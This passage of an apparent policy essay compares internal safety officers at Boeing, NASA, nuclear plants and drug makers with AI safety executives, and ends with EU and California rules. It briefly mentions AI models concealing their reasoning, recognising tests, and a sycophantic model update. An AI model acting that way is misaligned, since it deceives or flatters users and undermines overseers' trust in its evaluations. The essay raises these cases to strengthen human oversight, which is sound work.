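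Don Ruhmann, an engineer who had run Boeing's development programmes for new aircraft, succeeded Delaney in March 2025. The safety officer now sits on the company's Executive Council and is accountable to the board's safety committee, according to his official Boeing biography, *Don Ruhmann*. In Aerospace America's *Don Ruhmann, Boeing’s chief aerospace safety officer*, an interview from January 2026, Ruhmann described a staff of just over 1,200, including the engineers who carry out the safety analyses needed to certify an aircraft. The team also helped model how building more MAX aircraft each month would affect the chance of a defect getting through.

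This post is much stronger than its title suggests, because it comes with staff, technical knowledge, access to directors and a say in decisions about speed. Ruhmann's background is in building aircraft, which should help in working with the engineers but may make their assumptions harder to notice.

It is harder to say whether employees are now less afraid. Ruhmann still listed making people comfortable with Speak Up as a goal, and said that progress on culture is "hard to measure until you get out and actually feel it". That may be true, but the panel found in 2023 that managers already felt good about the company's culture, so their impressions may not show whether it has improved. In June 2025 the NTSB recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to examine the culture.

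### Challenger and Columbia

NASA approves its own crewed missions, so its internal safety staff matter even more than an aircraft manufacturer's. It has lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986. In a telephone conference with NASA the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold because the rubber seals might fail. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The presidential commission under William Rogers was surprised that, in many hours of testimony, no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite them to the telephone conference.

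The commission titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". At two NASA centres, the safety offices answered to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. NASA had also cut the number of safety staff. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth on its flight safety, which together made about a third of a full-time job. The commission recommended a separate safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator, and NASA created one within months.

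The new office had the right reporting line but not enough control over money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was still recommending that NASA fund its safety organisations centrally instead of through the programmes they checked.

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, because insulating foam had made a hole in its wing during launch. Engineers had tried to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had not pursued them. Safety staff attended the meetings this time, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they went along with the analysis when they should have questioned it. They depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and the programme also controlled the schedule, budget, technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

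Dependence explains only part of this silence. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures, but it had never destroyed a shuttle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same way of thinking in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she argued that engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, but each flight that returned with damaged seals made the damage seem more normal. A safety officer with a separate budget would have seen the same run of successful flights and might have drawn the same conclusion.

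### NASA's independent technical authority

The Columbia board recommended moving several decisions from the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. The authority would own the technical standards, be the only body able to grant waivers from them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Waivers were a concern because the programme had granted more than 3,000 of them for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and more than a third of those had not been reviewed in ten years.

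NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority, with specialists who each held a personal warrant over one technical field. It later set up separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health, which run up to the Administrator without passing through the programme. The programme manager is still responsible for the mission, but can accept a significant remaining safety risk only after the relevant technical authority agrees and the people who would be exposed to it consent. Disputes go up level by level, if necessary to the Administrator. In 2003, NASA also founded an Engineering and Safety Center so that objectors could get tests done without asking the programme to pay.

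The arrangement was soon tested in public. In June 2006, at the review before the shuttle Discovery's next flight, both the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared themselves "no-go" because foam could still come off one part of the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if they found damage. For that reason, Scolese and O'Connor did not press their objection further. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

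The landing doesn't prove Griffin right, because even with a one in 50 chance of being lost, the shuttle would have come back 98% of the time. But the procedure worked as well as it could. Two named officials objected before the launch, Griffin, who had final authority, heard them and explained his decision in public, and neither objector lost his job. O'Connor stayed in his post until 2011, and Scolese later served as acting Administrator. No AI developer has yet produced a comparable record of a disagreement over a release.

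Independence was enough to get the objection to the top of NASA in 2006, which had not happened in 1986 or 2003, but it was not enough to make the objection prevail. That would have required giving Scolese or O'Connor a veto that Griffin could not lift, and Griffin would then have lost the final authority that makes an executive accountable.

An objection had more effect in August 2024, when NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts. Boeing thought the capsule was safe enough to carry them, but the NASA officials at the final review, including those responsible for engineering and safety, disagreed. The people with doubts worked for NASA, the customer, which could refuse to put its crew on board.

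### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some of the aviation methods that David Robinson wanted AI developers to borrow depend on things that those developers don't have.

An aircraft engineer knows many of the ways in which an aircraft can fail. Once somebody noticed that the four bolts were missing, the danger would have been obvious. An AI safety executive who finds that a model sometimes conceals its reasoning may have to argue about whether this matters at all. Aviation has surprises too, such as the first MAX crashes, but investigators could trace those to a particular sensor and a particular piece of software, and Boeing could redesign the system.

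The FAA's authority also supports people inside Boeing who say no. An aircraft can't enter service without a certificate, and the regulator was able to limit Boeing's production for nearly two years. An American AI developer needs no such certificate to release a model, so its safety executive relies mostly on authority the company grants. The FAA's outside check is weakened, however, because the agency delegates much of the work to Boeing's own employees. The NTSB also found that FAA surveillance had missed a problem that recurred for years.

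Aviation and AI also differ in how much experience they have to learn from. If a maintenance error happens on one flight in 10,000, an industry with ten million flights a year will see it about 1,000 times and can measure whether a new procedure reduces it. AI developers have plenty of data on small failures too, because people use their models constantly, but they know far less about which small failures lead to large ones.

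Spaceflight is the closer comparison in these respects. The shuttle flew only 135 times, NASA approved the flights itself, and its engineers were often working at the edge of what they understood. But NASA still saw damaged seals and falling foam before they killed anyone, and it could ground the fleet afterwards, whereas a developer cannot recall a model once somebody has copied its weights.

The reporting rules would be easier to transfer, because they do not require anyone to know how a disaster will happen. If OpenAI had been under the duty that Boeing now has, the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could have used a confidential channel, and a regulator would have received at least a summary within six months. That might still have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came only months after the warnings.

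## Nuclear power: oversight inside the operator

Several groups oversee an American nuclear plant, and one of them, the federal regulator, can keep the reactor shut for years. The industry, which David Robinson wanted AI developers to imitate, is therefore a good case for studying how much internal safety staff achieve without the regulator's power to back them.

### Who does what at a plant

The company that holds a nuclear plant's licence has the primary responsibility for its safety, according to *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, wrote the report with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979 to inspect its own plants.

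| Who | Main job | Answers to | Power to stop the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | Runs the plant from day to day | The chief nuclear officer, usually through a site vice president | Yes, as do the licensed operators in the control room |
| Chief nuclear officer | Runs all the company's reactors | Chief executive | Yes |
| Internal oversight staff | Audit the work and check that problems get fixed | Usually a senior manager outside production | Can often halt a faulty job, but not the reactor |
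| INPO | Inspects and grades plants, roughly every two years | The nuclear companies, which are its members | None |
| NRC | Licenses plants and keeps inspectors on site | Commissioners appointed by the president | Yes, by order |

A chief nuclear officer is responsible for electricity output as well as safety, so the job is not a safety executive's in the usual sense. The closest equivalent to a chief safety officer is the internal oversight staff. Federal quality rules require these staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule, but they mainly do audits. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows its plant grades to chief executives rather than the public, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

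### The engineers required after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators found that one reason was a failure to learn from similar events at other plants, so in September 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told newly licensed plants to set up an independent safety engineering group. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) describes each group as five full-time engineers who worked at the plant but reported to someone off site, outside the chain of command for producing power. They studied incidents at their own and similar plants and suggested how to prevent them. A group could cost more than half a million dollars a year.

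The engineers could not stop anything. The NRC's *Administrative Controls* includes a 1982 specification for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire that let them make detailed recommendations to a manager, with a footnote that they were "not responsible for sign-off function".

In 1982, Marcus and his team did 80 interviews with safety review staff at 13 plants. Two of the plants had created the group exactly as the NRC prescribed. The engineers there worked in a temporary building in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. A plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations, then held thumb and forefinger about a quarter of an inch apart to show how many the plant had acted on.

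Two other plants had set up very similar groups voluntarily. Staff there said that the engineers had years of operating experience and knew what was possible, and that the plants promptly carried out their recommendations. These groups also had five engineers and an off-site reporting line, so neither feature can explain why one plant acted on its engineers' recommendations and another did not. Marcus thinks the plants differed because managers accept a check they have chosen and adapted but resist one that a regulator imposes.

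The figures fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it. In 1982 the five plants that strictly followed the NRC's rules averaged 34 safety events caused by human error, compared with 11 at the eight that adapted them. But those five had already had nearly twice as many events of all kinds in 1981 (93 against 49), before the new arrangements were supposed to take effect. Good managers may both run a safer plant and take advice more readily. Several of the 13 plants also had no such group, because the requirement applied only to new plants.

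The requirement later became weaker. Seabrook's operator applied to stop maintaining a five-person group, according to a record released as *Forwards LAR 93-08 to license NPF-86* (2020). Then, in *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995), the NRC told all operators they could move the requirement from the technical specifications, which are part of the licence, to their quality assurance plans. Many companies wanted to reorganise without amending a licence each time. Operators still had to describe the group's functions in similar detail and get the NRC's approval to reduce their commitments, but the agency was already reconsidering when to require that approval.

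### Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubing and corroded the steel. Only a stainless steel lining about 3/8 of an inch thick remained at that spot, and it was not designed to hold the vessel together. According to the NRC, if the lining had failed, the reactor would have lost coolant and the emergency systems would have had to take over. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

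There had been warning signs for years. Acid deposits built up on the vessel head, and staff had to change air filters far more often than normal because rust clogged them. Managers repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean. In the spring of 2000, the operator, FirstEnergy, restarted the reactor with deposits still on the head, yet its quality auditors praised the engineers for cleaning it thoroughly. The auditors had the independence the rules required, but they seem to have accepted the engineers' account without checking the head themselves.

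The regulator was slow to act too. In 2001, after similar reactors elsewhere had developed cracks, the NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to keep the reactor running until it was refuelled at the end of March. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, 47 days past the deadline. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision.

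In April 2005 the NRC proposed the largest fine in its history, $5.45 million, in *EA-05-071* (2005). The agency announced that $5 million was for restarting and running the reactor in 2000 without finding and stopping the leak, and the rest was for other violations, including giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information. It also barred one of the plant's system engineers from nuclear work for five years. FirstEnergy paid another $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department.

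The shutdown cost FirstEnergy far more than the fine. According to the NRC, the company had to replace the vessel head and change the plant's safety culture before restarting, which took about two years. A 900-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $864,000 a day (900 × 24 × $40). At that rate, the record fine equaled about six days of revenue, while two years of lost output would come to roughly $630 million. An oversight officer who had insisted on a proper inspection in 2000 could have saved FirstEnergy most of that, but managers at the time would have seen only the cost of a longer outage.

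### Millstone

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the dispute was about how managers treated employees who reported problems. All three reactors were shut by the spring of 1996. That October, the NRC (1996) announced that a review had blamed the work environment and management failures for the continuing trouble over employees' concerns, and it issued an order the same day.

The order, *EA-96-439* (1996), required Northeast Utilities, the plant's owner, to submit a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and making sure that people could raise them without fear. The company also had to hire an independent third party to oversee the plan. The overseers could not have worked on Millstone before, and the NRC had to approve their qualifications. They were to audit how the company handled concerns and investigated claims of retaliation, survey employees, and send their findings to the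 company and the NRC at the same time, so that managers could not soften them before the regulator saw them.

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC accepted them. A company that chooses and pays its own overseer can pick a lenient one. Public meetings provided some protection against this. According to an NRC transcript, the consultants, the company and the NRC discussed progress at about a dozen of them near the plant.

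Like the five engineers in the parking lot, Little Harbor had no authority over the reactors. But Northeast Utilities had to satisfy the order before it could restart any of them (NRC, 1998), so ignoring the consultants could prolong a very expensive shutdown. In May 1998 the commissioners agreed that the company had improved enough to support restarting Unit 3, provided Little Harbor continued its oversight afterwards (NRC, 1999). The company had also brought in new leaders, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the consultants.

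The NRC did not extend this kind of oversight to every plant. Its commissioners later rejected a staff proposal for a general rule on overseeing whether employees feel free to raise concerns, and asked for guidance on good practice instead, according to *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. Plants do have programmes for reporting concerns outside the normal management chain. Dan Stoddard, chief nuclear officer of Millstone's later owner, Dominion Energy, told a newspaper's editorial board that every nuclear plant has one and that employees can also go straight to the NRC (The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). He also said Millstone's employees were not afraid to speak up, but employees who are afraid may not tell a senior manager.

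### The rule against retaliation

Federal law already prohibited retaliation when Millstone's employees were complaining of it. The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.7, *Employee protection* (2011), bars companies that hold or seek a licence, and their contractors and subcontractors, from dismissing employees or worsening their pay or conditions for doing something the law protects.

Protected acts include telling the NRC or the employer about a suspected violation, refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is unlawful, and testifying. An employer can still discipline an employee for other reasons. The rule does not protect employees who deliberately break safety requirements on their own initiative.

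After a breach, the NRC can fine the company or act against its licence. Separately, the employee can file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days and may get the job back, with lost pay and compensation. A statute, the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, gives the employee the right to complain.

The rule is most useful to an internal safety officer because it covers warnings to the employer as well as to the government, so an auditor can qualify without becoming a public whistleblower. But it only forbids punishment for the warning. It would not have made anyone at Davis-Besse inspect the vessel head, and employees may still stay silent if they expect a long legal fight over why they lost their jobs.

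### Naval Reactors and Rickover's principle

The director of Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear programme, has more secure authority over safety than any official at an AI developer is known to have. The director is responsible for the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers from design to disposal, including how crews are trained and how they operate the reactors. The director also heads the programme's offices in both the Navy and the Department of Energy.

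President Reagan set the terms of the director's job in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982). The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and the president must approve the appointment. The term is eight years unless the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy agree to end it early or extend it. Congress has kept the order in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025), so a president cannot withdraw it alone. The director reports to the Secretary of Energy through another official but also has direct access to the Secretary (U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*).

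This protection is strong but incomplete. One Secretary can't dismiss the director alone, but two can do so together without proving misconduct, and both serve the same president. The fixed term also limits the director. Reagan signed the order the day after Admiral Hyman Rickover retired, having run the programme for more than 30 years.

Rickover believed that responsibility had to belong to a particular person. People could delegate work or share responsibility for it without reducing their own. If nobody could name the person responsible after something went wrong, he argued, then nobody had ever really been responsible. He also interviewed prospective nuclear officers himself and kept representatives at shipyards and laboratories who reported directly to him, so he had a source of information besides the managers in charge.

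The director of Naval Reactors therefore controls the design, rather than checking other people's designs as a separate safety officer would. This arrangement is close to the view that safety belongs with the builders. But the director does not command the fleet, and so has less reason to cut a repair short to get a submarine to sea. The Columbia accident board held up Naval Reactors as an example for NASA partly because the programme separates technical authority from operations.

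The programme reports that it has never had a reactor accident, whereas the Soviet navy had several, including one aboard the submarine K-19 in 1961 that killed crew members. Rickover's methods probably explain part of the difference, but the two navies also differed in their reactor designs, training and budgets. Much of the American programme is also secret, so outsiders can't easily check its record on smaller failures.

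### How much depends on the regulator

The directors of the company that owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania did not act on criticism from inspectors without legal power until the regulator had shut the reactors. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how those inspectors, from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the reactors shut after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

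At both Peach Bottom and Millstone, people who could only advise had much more influence once the NRC was keeping the reactors shut. The NRC doesn't deserve all the credit, because a regulator depends heavily on what people inside the plant find and report. At Davis-Besse, it had the power to close the reactor but lacked accurate information about the condition of the vessel head. Its pressure for an inspection helped lead the plant's own workers to find the hole.

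Naval Reactors seems to be the exception, since the NRC does not license the Navy's reactors and cannot order them to shut down. But the director of Naval Reactors has much of the authority over them that the NRC has over civilian reactors, and the technical staff to use it. An AI safety executive with no regulator to appeal to would need powers closer to the director's than to those of the five engineers at Seabrook.

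In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules to carry out an executive order (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The proposal would cut routine reporting and record-keeping and revise what existing plants must report about non-emergency events. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the new rules would keep strong safety margins. But if plants send the agency fewer reports, it will depend more on its own inspectors and on plant employees willing to contact it.

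## Pharmaceuticals: officers whose signature the law requires

In the European Union, a medicine maker can't sell a batch until a particular person, often one of its own employees, has signed for it. The law gives that person roughly the power that supporters of independent safety executives want at AI developers, though over a much narrower question. The five safety engineers at the Seabrook nuclear plant had no such power and could only recommend changes.

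### Three roles and what each can stop

A Qualified Person (QP) signs to certify that the company made and checked a batch as the law requires. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a manufacturer must have at least one QP to get a licence. Candidates normally need a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and at least two years of practical experience. QPs are personally answerable for their work. The directive lets member states bind them to a professional code of conduct and suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

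The qualified person for pharmacovigilance oversees the monitoring of side effects once a medicine is on sale. The company must tell regulators who this officer is and give the officer enough authority to influence how the monitoring works. The officer can't stop sales but has power over the information regulators receive. The company has to report serious suspected side effects within 15 days, and regulators can then restrict or suspend the medicine.

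American law requires every drug manufacturer to have a department, the quality control unit, that can reject raw materials, containers, labels and finished drugs, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019). The unit also approves or rejects the specifications and procedures that affect a drug's quality, according to FindLaw's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, so production managers can't loosen a limit that a batch has failed without its approval. Since *United States v. Park*, a 1975 case about rats in a food warehouse, courts have also been able to convict executives personally if they had the authority to prevent a violation, even if they didn't know about it.

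### One batch, from the factory to the warehouse

Suppose a European company makes 200,000 blood pressure tablets and has promised them to a wholesaler by Friday. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the EU's guide to batch release, leads to roughly this sequence:

1. Production staff make the tablets and record each step. The batch then goes into quarantine, either at the factory or at another approved site, behind a physical barrier or a software lock that keeps it out of saleable stock.
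2. The laboratory tests samples against the specification in the medicine's marketing authorisation. Say that each tablet must contain 95% to 105% of the stated dose, and that at least 80% of the drug must dissolve within 30 minutes.
3. Quality staff check the records. They notice that a dryer ran 20 minutes longer than the approved process allows, and they investigate.
4. The QP personally makes sure that the manufacturer's licence permits certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements and that the register will contain an entry for the batch. The QP is also responsible for 21 other points, from supplier audits to staff training, but can delegate the checks.
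5. The QP certifies the batch in the register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years, and formally notifies the warehouse. Only now may the tablets go on sale.

In the dryer case, the QP may still choose to certify the tablets if they meet their specification and a risk assessment finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. The commercial director can dispute that assessment, pay for a faster investigation or ask the wholesaler to wait. But neither the director nor the chief executive can lawfully sign in the QP's place or ship the tablets without a signature. At NASA, by contrast, Michael Griffin could launch the shuttle despite two formal objections.

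If only 76% of the drug dissolves in time, the QP has no discretion either. The European Commission's guide lets the QP be lenient about the process only when the medicine meets the registered specification. This probably protects the QP from a good deal of pressure, since there is little point in pressuring someone who isn't allowed to give way.

The company could dismiss a stubborn QP, but if it had no other, it couldn't release anything until it found a replacement. It would also have to tell the regulator immediately about an unexpected change of QP. *Annex 16* doesn't forbid a company with several QPs from asking a more agreeable one to look at the dryer problem. The second QP would then be answerable for the decision.

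### The reports that Roche had not reviewed

In early 2012, inspectors from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, made a routine visit to the UK headquarters of the Swiss drug maker Roche. The company identified about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme that nobody had assessed for possible side effects. The European Medicines Agency (2012) announced that these included 15,161 reports of deaths. Inspectors also found shortcomings in the handling of about 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 from clinical trials.

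The number of deaths is less alarming than it sounds. The programme helped patients with insurance and payment, so it recorded every death, whatever the cause, and its medicines included cancer drugs. The agency had no evidence at the time that patients had been harmed, but nobody could tell whether the reports showed a safety problem without reading them.

Roche had the officer that the law required. Peter De Veene had been its qualified person for pharmacovigilance since June 2011, about seven months before the inspection, according to *Roche v SOS for Health* (Carr, 2014), a High Court judgment on a later dispute about the inspections. Roche's American subsidiary, Genentech, ran the programme with contractors, and the MHRA concluded that Genentech and one contractor had received reports of adverse events without passing them on. The reports had never entered Roche's global safety database,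 according to *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions* (Wise, 2012). It is unclear whether De Veene knew about them, but an officer who relied on the database would have missed them, however much authority he had over the people who ran it.

The regulators responded quickly at first. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave Roche six days to submit a revised plan for working through the backlog. The MHRA decided in July 2012 not to refer the matter for criminal investigation, but in October the EMA opened the first case under a regulation that allowed fines of up to 5% of a company's EU turnover. In 2013 Genentech found about 1.2 million more records that might contain safety data, and the MHRA inspected both companies again.

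The case continued for four more years. Roche faced a fine of up to $685 million, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. The European Commission closed the case without a penalty in December 2017 because it was satisfied with the company's remedies, according to its *Pharma investigations* (2017). The European Medicines Agency's *Infringement procedure against Roche* reports that the extra data had revealed no important new safety concerns and had not changed the approved use of any of the medicines.

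Roche therefore failed mainly because its monitoring system did not cover what its subsidiary and contractors heard from patients, although its legal duty did. An AI safety executive could similarly miss warnings sent to a customer support contractor or to a cloud company that resells the model.

### Ranbaxy's failed tests

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, kept selling the drugs after it received the test results. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges, including making false statements to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and distributing adulterated drugs from two Indian factories (Skadden, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013). Under American law, a drug can count as adulterated just because the company broke manufacturing rules, so the term doesn't prove that the tablets were harmful. Ranbaxy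 agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

Ranbaxy admitted that its test records were incomplete. It had also kept distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed stability testing, which checks whether a medicine keeps its quality on the shelf (*Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*). The FDA's rules gave the company three working days to report such a failure. American law gave Ranbaxy's quality control unit the authority to reject the drug, so the unit must have either not used that authority or been unable to enforce it.

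It isn't publicly clear what the unit's managers knew, though somebody had run the test and seen the result. There is more evidence about what people elsewhere in the company knew. Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that a court unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit on the day of the plea. In a longer investigation that week, Eban wrote that the head of research, Rajinder Kumar, had told a committee of directors in 2004 about false data on more than 200 products. Kumar soon resigned. Dinesh Thakur, who had gathered the evidence for him, also left and contacted the FDA in 2005. By this account, the warning reached the board, where supporters of independent safety executives want warnings to go, but the directors did not act on it adequately.

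The FDA sent Ranbaxy a public warning letter about its Paonta Sahib factory in June 2006, about a year after Thakur had contacted the agency. In 2008 it issued an import alert over repeated breaches of the manufacturing rules, according to *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever* (Gaffney, 2013). A court-approved agreement in 2012 required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert and set up a separate office responsible for reliable data. But in January 2014 FDA inspectors reported that staff at another Ranbaxy factory, in Toansa, had retested failing materials until they got acceptable results.

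### How independent the officers are

The Roche and Ranbaxy cases are famous because so much went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often managers pressure the people who sign. Surveys don't help much either. According to GMP-Verlag, the European Qualified Persons Association surveyed its members in March 2020, but asked whether they could certify batches remotely.

Inspection data are a little more useful. For years, one of the FDA's most common complaints about drug makers has been that they don't put the quality unit's procedures in writing or don't follow them. Most of these findings probably reflect poor paperwork rather than pressure. But in one inspection report that FDAnews reproduced, someone outside the quality unit had reviewed the production and laboratory records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released it. The company's written procedures didn't mention the unit's authority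 to approve or reject batches, although federal law had granted that authority for decades.

European law doesn't require QPs to be independent either. A manufacturing licence holder with the right qualifications may serve as QP, so the owner of a small company can sign off on medicines they profit from. The law relies more on competence and the threat of personal consequences. A new EU medicines law enters into force on December 23, 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). But it does little to ease the conditions for qualifying as a QP, according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

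### What a signature on an AI model would certify

A QP's certificate doesn't state that the medicine is safe. It states that the company followed the manufacturing rules and the terms of the marketing authorisation for this batch. Regulators decided earlier, largely on the evidence of clinical trials, that the medicine's benefits outweighed its risks. An AI certificate modelled on the QP's could cover the following:

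| What a QP makes sure of | What a model's signatory could certify |
|---|---|
| The batch comes from approved sites and an approved process | The company is releasing the version it tested, with the same safeguards |
| Laboratory results meet the specification | Every required test is finished, and the results are within limits fixed beforehand |
| Staff have investigated unexpected results | Staff have investigated oddities, such as signs that the model recognised a test |
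| Complaints and recalls don't count against the batch | Incidents with earlier versions don't undermine the case for release |

The first row would be fairly easy to check with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Release software could also block a model from running without the signatory's digital key, just as tablets stay in the locked warehouse until they are certified. That might have prevented Microsoft's unreviewed trial of the new Bing in India.

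The test results are harder to certify, and Toansa shows one reason. Suppose a model is over the limit but has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test. If the company runs the test three times, the model has about a 66% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.7³). The certificate would therefore have to list every run, including the failed ones.

The main obstacle is that nobody can yet specify which test results would show a new AI model to be safe. For drugs, by contrast, chemists can measure the dose in a tablet, and trials have shown what that dose does to patients. A signatory who relied on OpenAI's standard tests could have certified the sycophantic update of April 2025 in good faith, and the testers who had doubts about it had no agreed limit to cite.

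AI companies' safety frameworks are the nearest substitute for a medicine's specification, but a drug maker needs regulators' approval to loosen a specification. Anthropic narrowed its own security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A signatory could follow such rules exactly and still certify a model against a limit the company had just changed. Developers could reduce this problem by filing their limits with a regulator or outside assessor before testing begins.

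A new frontier model is also more like a new medicine than a new batch of an existing one, and no drug company can approve its own new medicine. A signature like the QP's would suit the smaller releases that follow, such as updates, changes to safeguards and new products built on the same model. The signature could support an outside decision on the first release, but not replace it.

Alternatively, the signatory could certify a judgement, for instance that the safety case is convincing. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer do something similar when they approve a Risk Report. But a judgement is harder to defend under pressure than a measurement. A QP can end an argument by pointing to the 76%, whereas a signatory who finds a safety case unconvincing has to keep arguing with colleagues who may know the model better.

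Personal liability would give the signatory more authority, perhaps too much. If the law punished people for approving a dangerous model but not for delaying a harmless one, a sensible signatory would refuse whenever there was doubt, as there always is with a new model. QPs face the same imbalance, but they have a good defence if the batch met its specification. It would be unfair to hold someone personally liable for a model's safety before anyone can say what they should have checked.

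A certificate limited to facts would avoid much of this. The signatory would confirm which version the company was releasing, which tests it had run, every result and any unresolved objections. Existing legal duties on AI developers fall mostly on the company, so the certificate would add a duty on a named person. In the hypothetical launch, the signatory might not have known whether the model was above the 25% threshold, but would have had to list the 31% result or sign a false statement.

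## What protects an AI safety executive who says no?

An AI safety executive who refuses to approve a model usually has only a company policy, which the company can change, and an employment contract, which in California either side can normally end without giving a reason. By contrast, European law supports a Qualified Person who refuses to certify a batch of medicine. The several laws and agreements that now affect the AI safety executive's job protect some warnings, and one favours having a senior executive who is independent of research, but none lets the executive stop a release or makes them hard to dismiss.

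### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific about who should do what. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment concerns responsibility for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Signatories can allocate this responsibility in their own way, but the code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be adequate:

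- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles the risks.
- The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. This person must not also be in charge of research or product development.
- Somebody, such as a head of internal audit, assures the board that the whole system is adequate.

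This is close to the three lines of defence model. A company whose safety lead also runs research would have to give the monitoring job to someone else or justify a different arrangement.

Signatories also promise enough staff, money, information and computing power for the people responsible. When Jan Leike's team didn't get the chips OpenAI had promised, he could cite only the company's own promise, whereas a successor could cite a commitment that a regulator can ask about. The code is weaker on retaliation, since it lists the absence of retaliation only as one sign of a healthy culture. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but safety staff in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it.

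Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models under the AI Act since August 2026.

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that makes staff follow it. It doesn't require a safety executive, a budget or a board committee. It does forbid developers to punish employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they give certain warnings. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The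 testers who disliked OpenAI's sycophantic update would probably not have been protected.

An employee can make a protected warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, so directors could learn of a problem that the chief executive had not mentioned.

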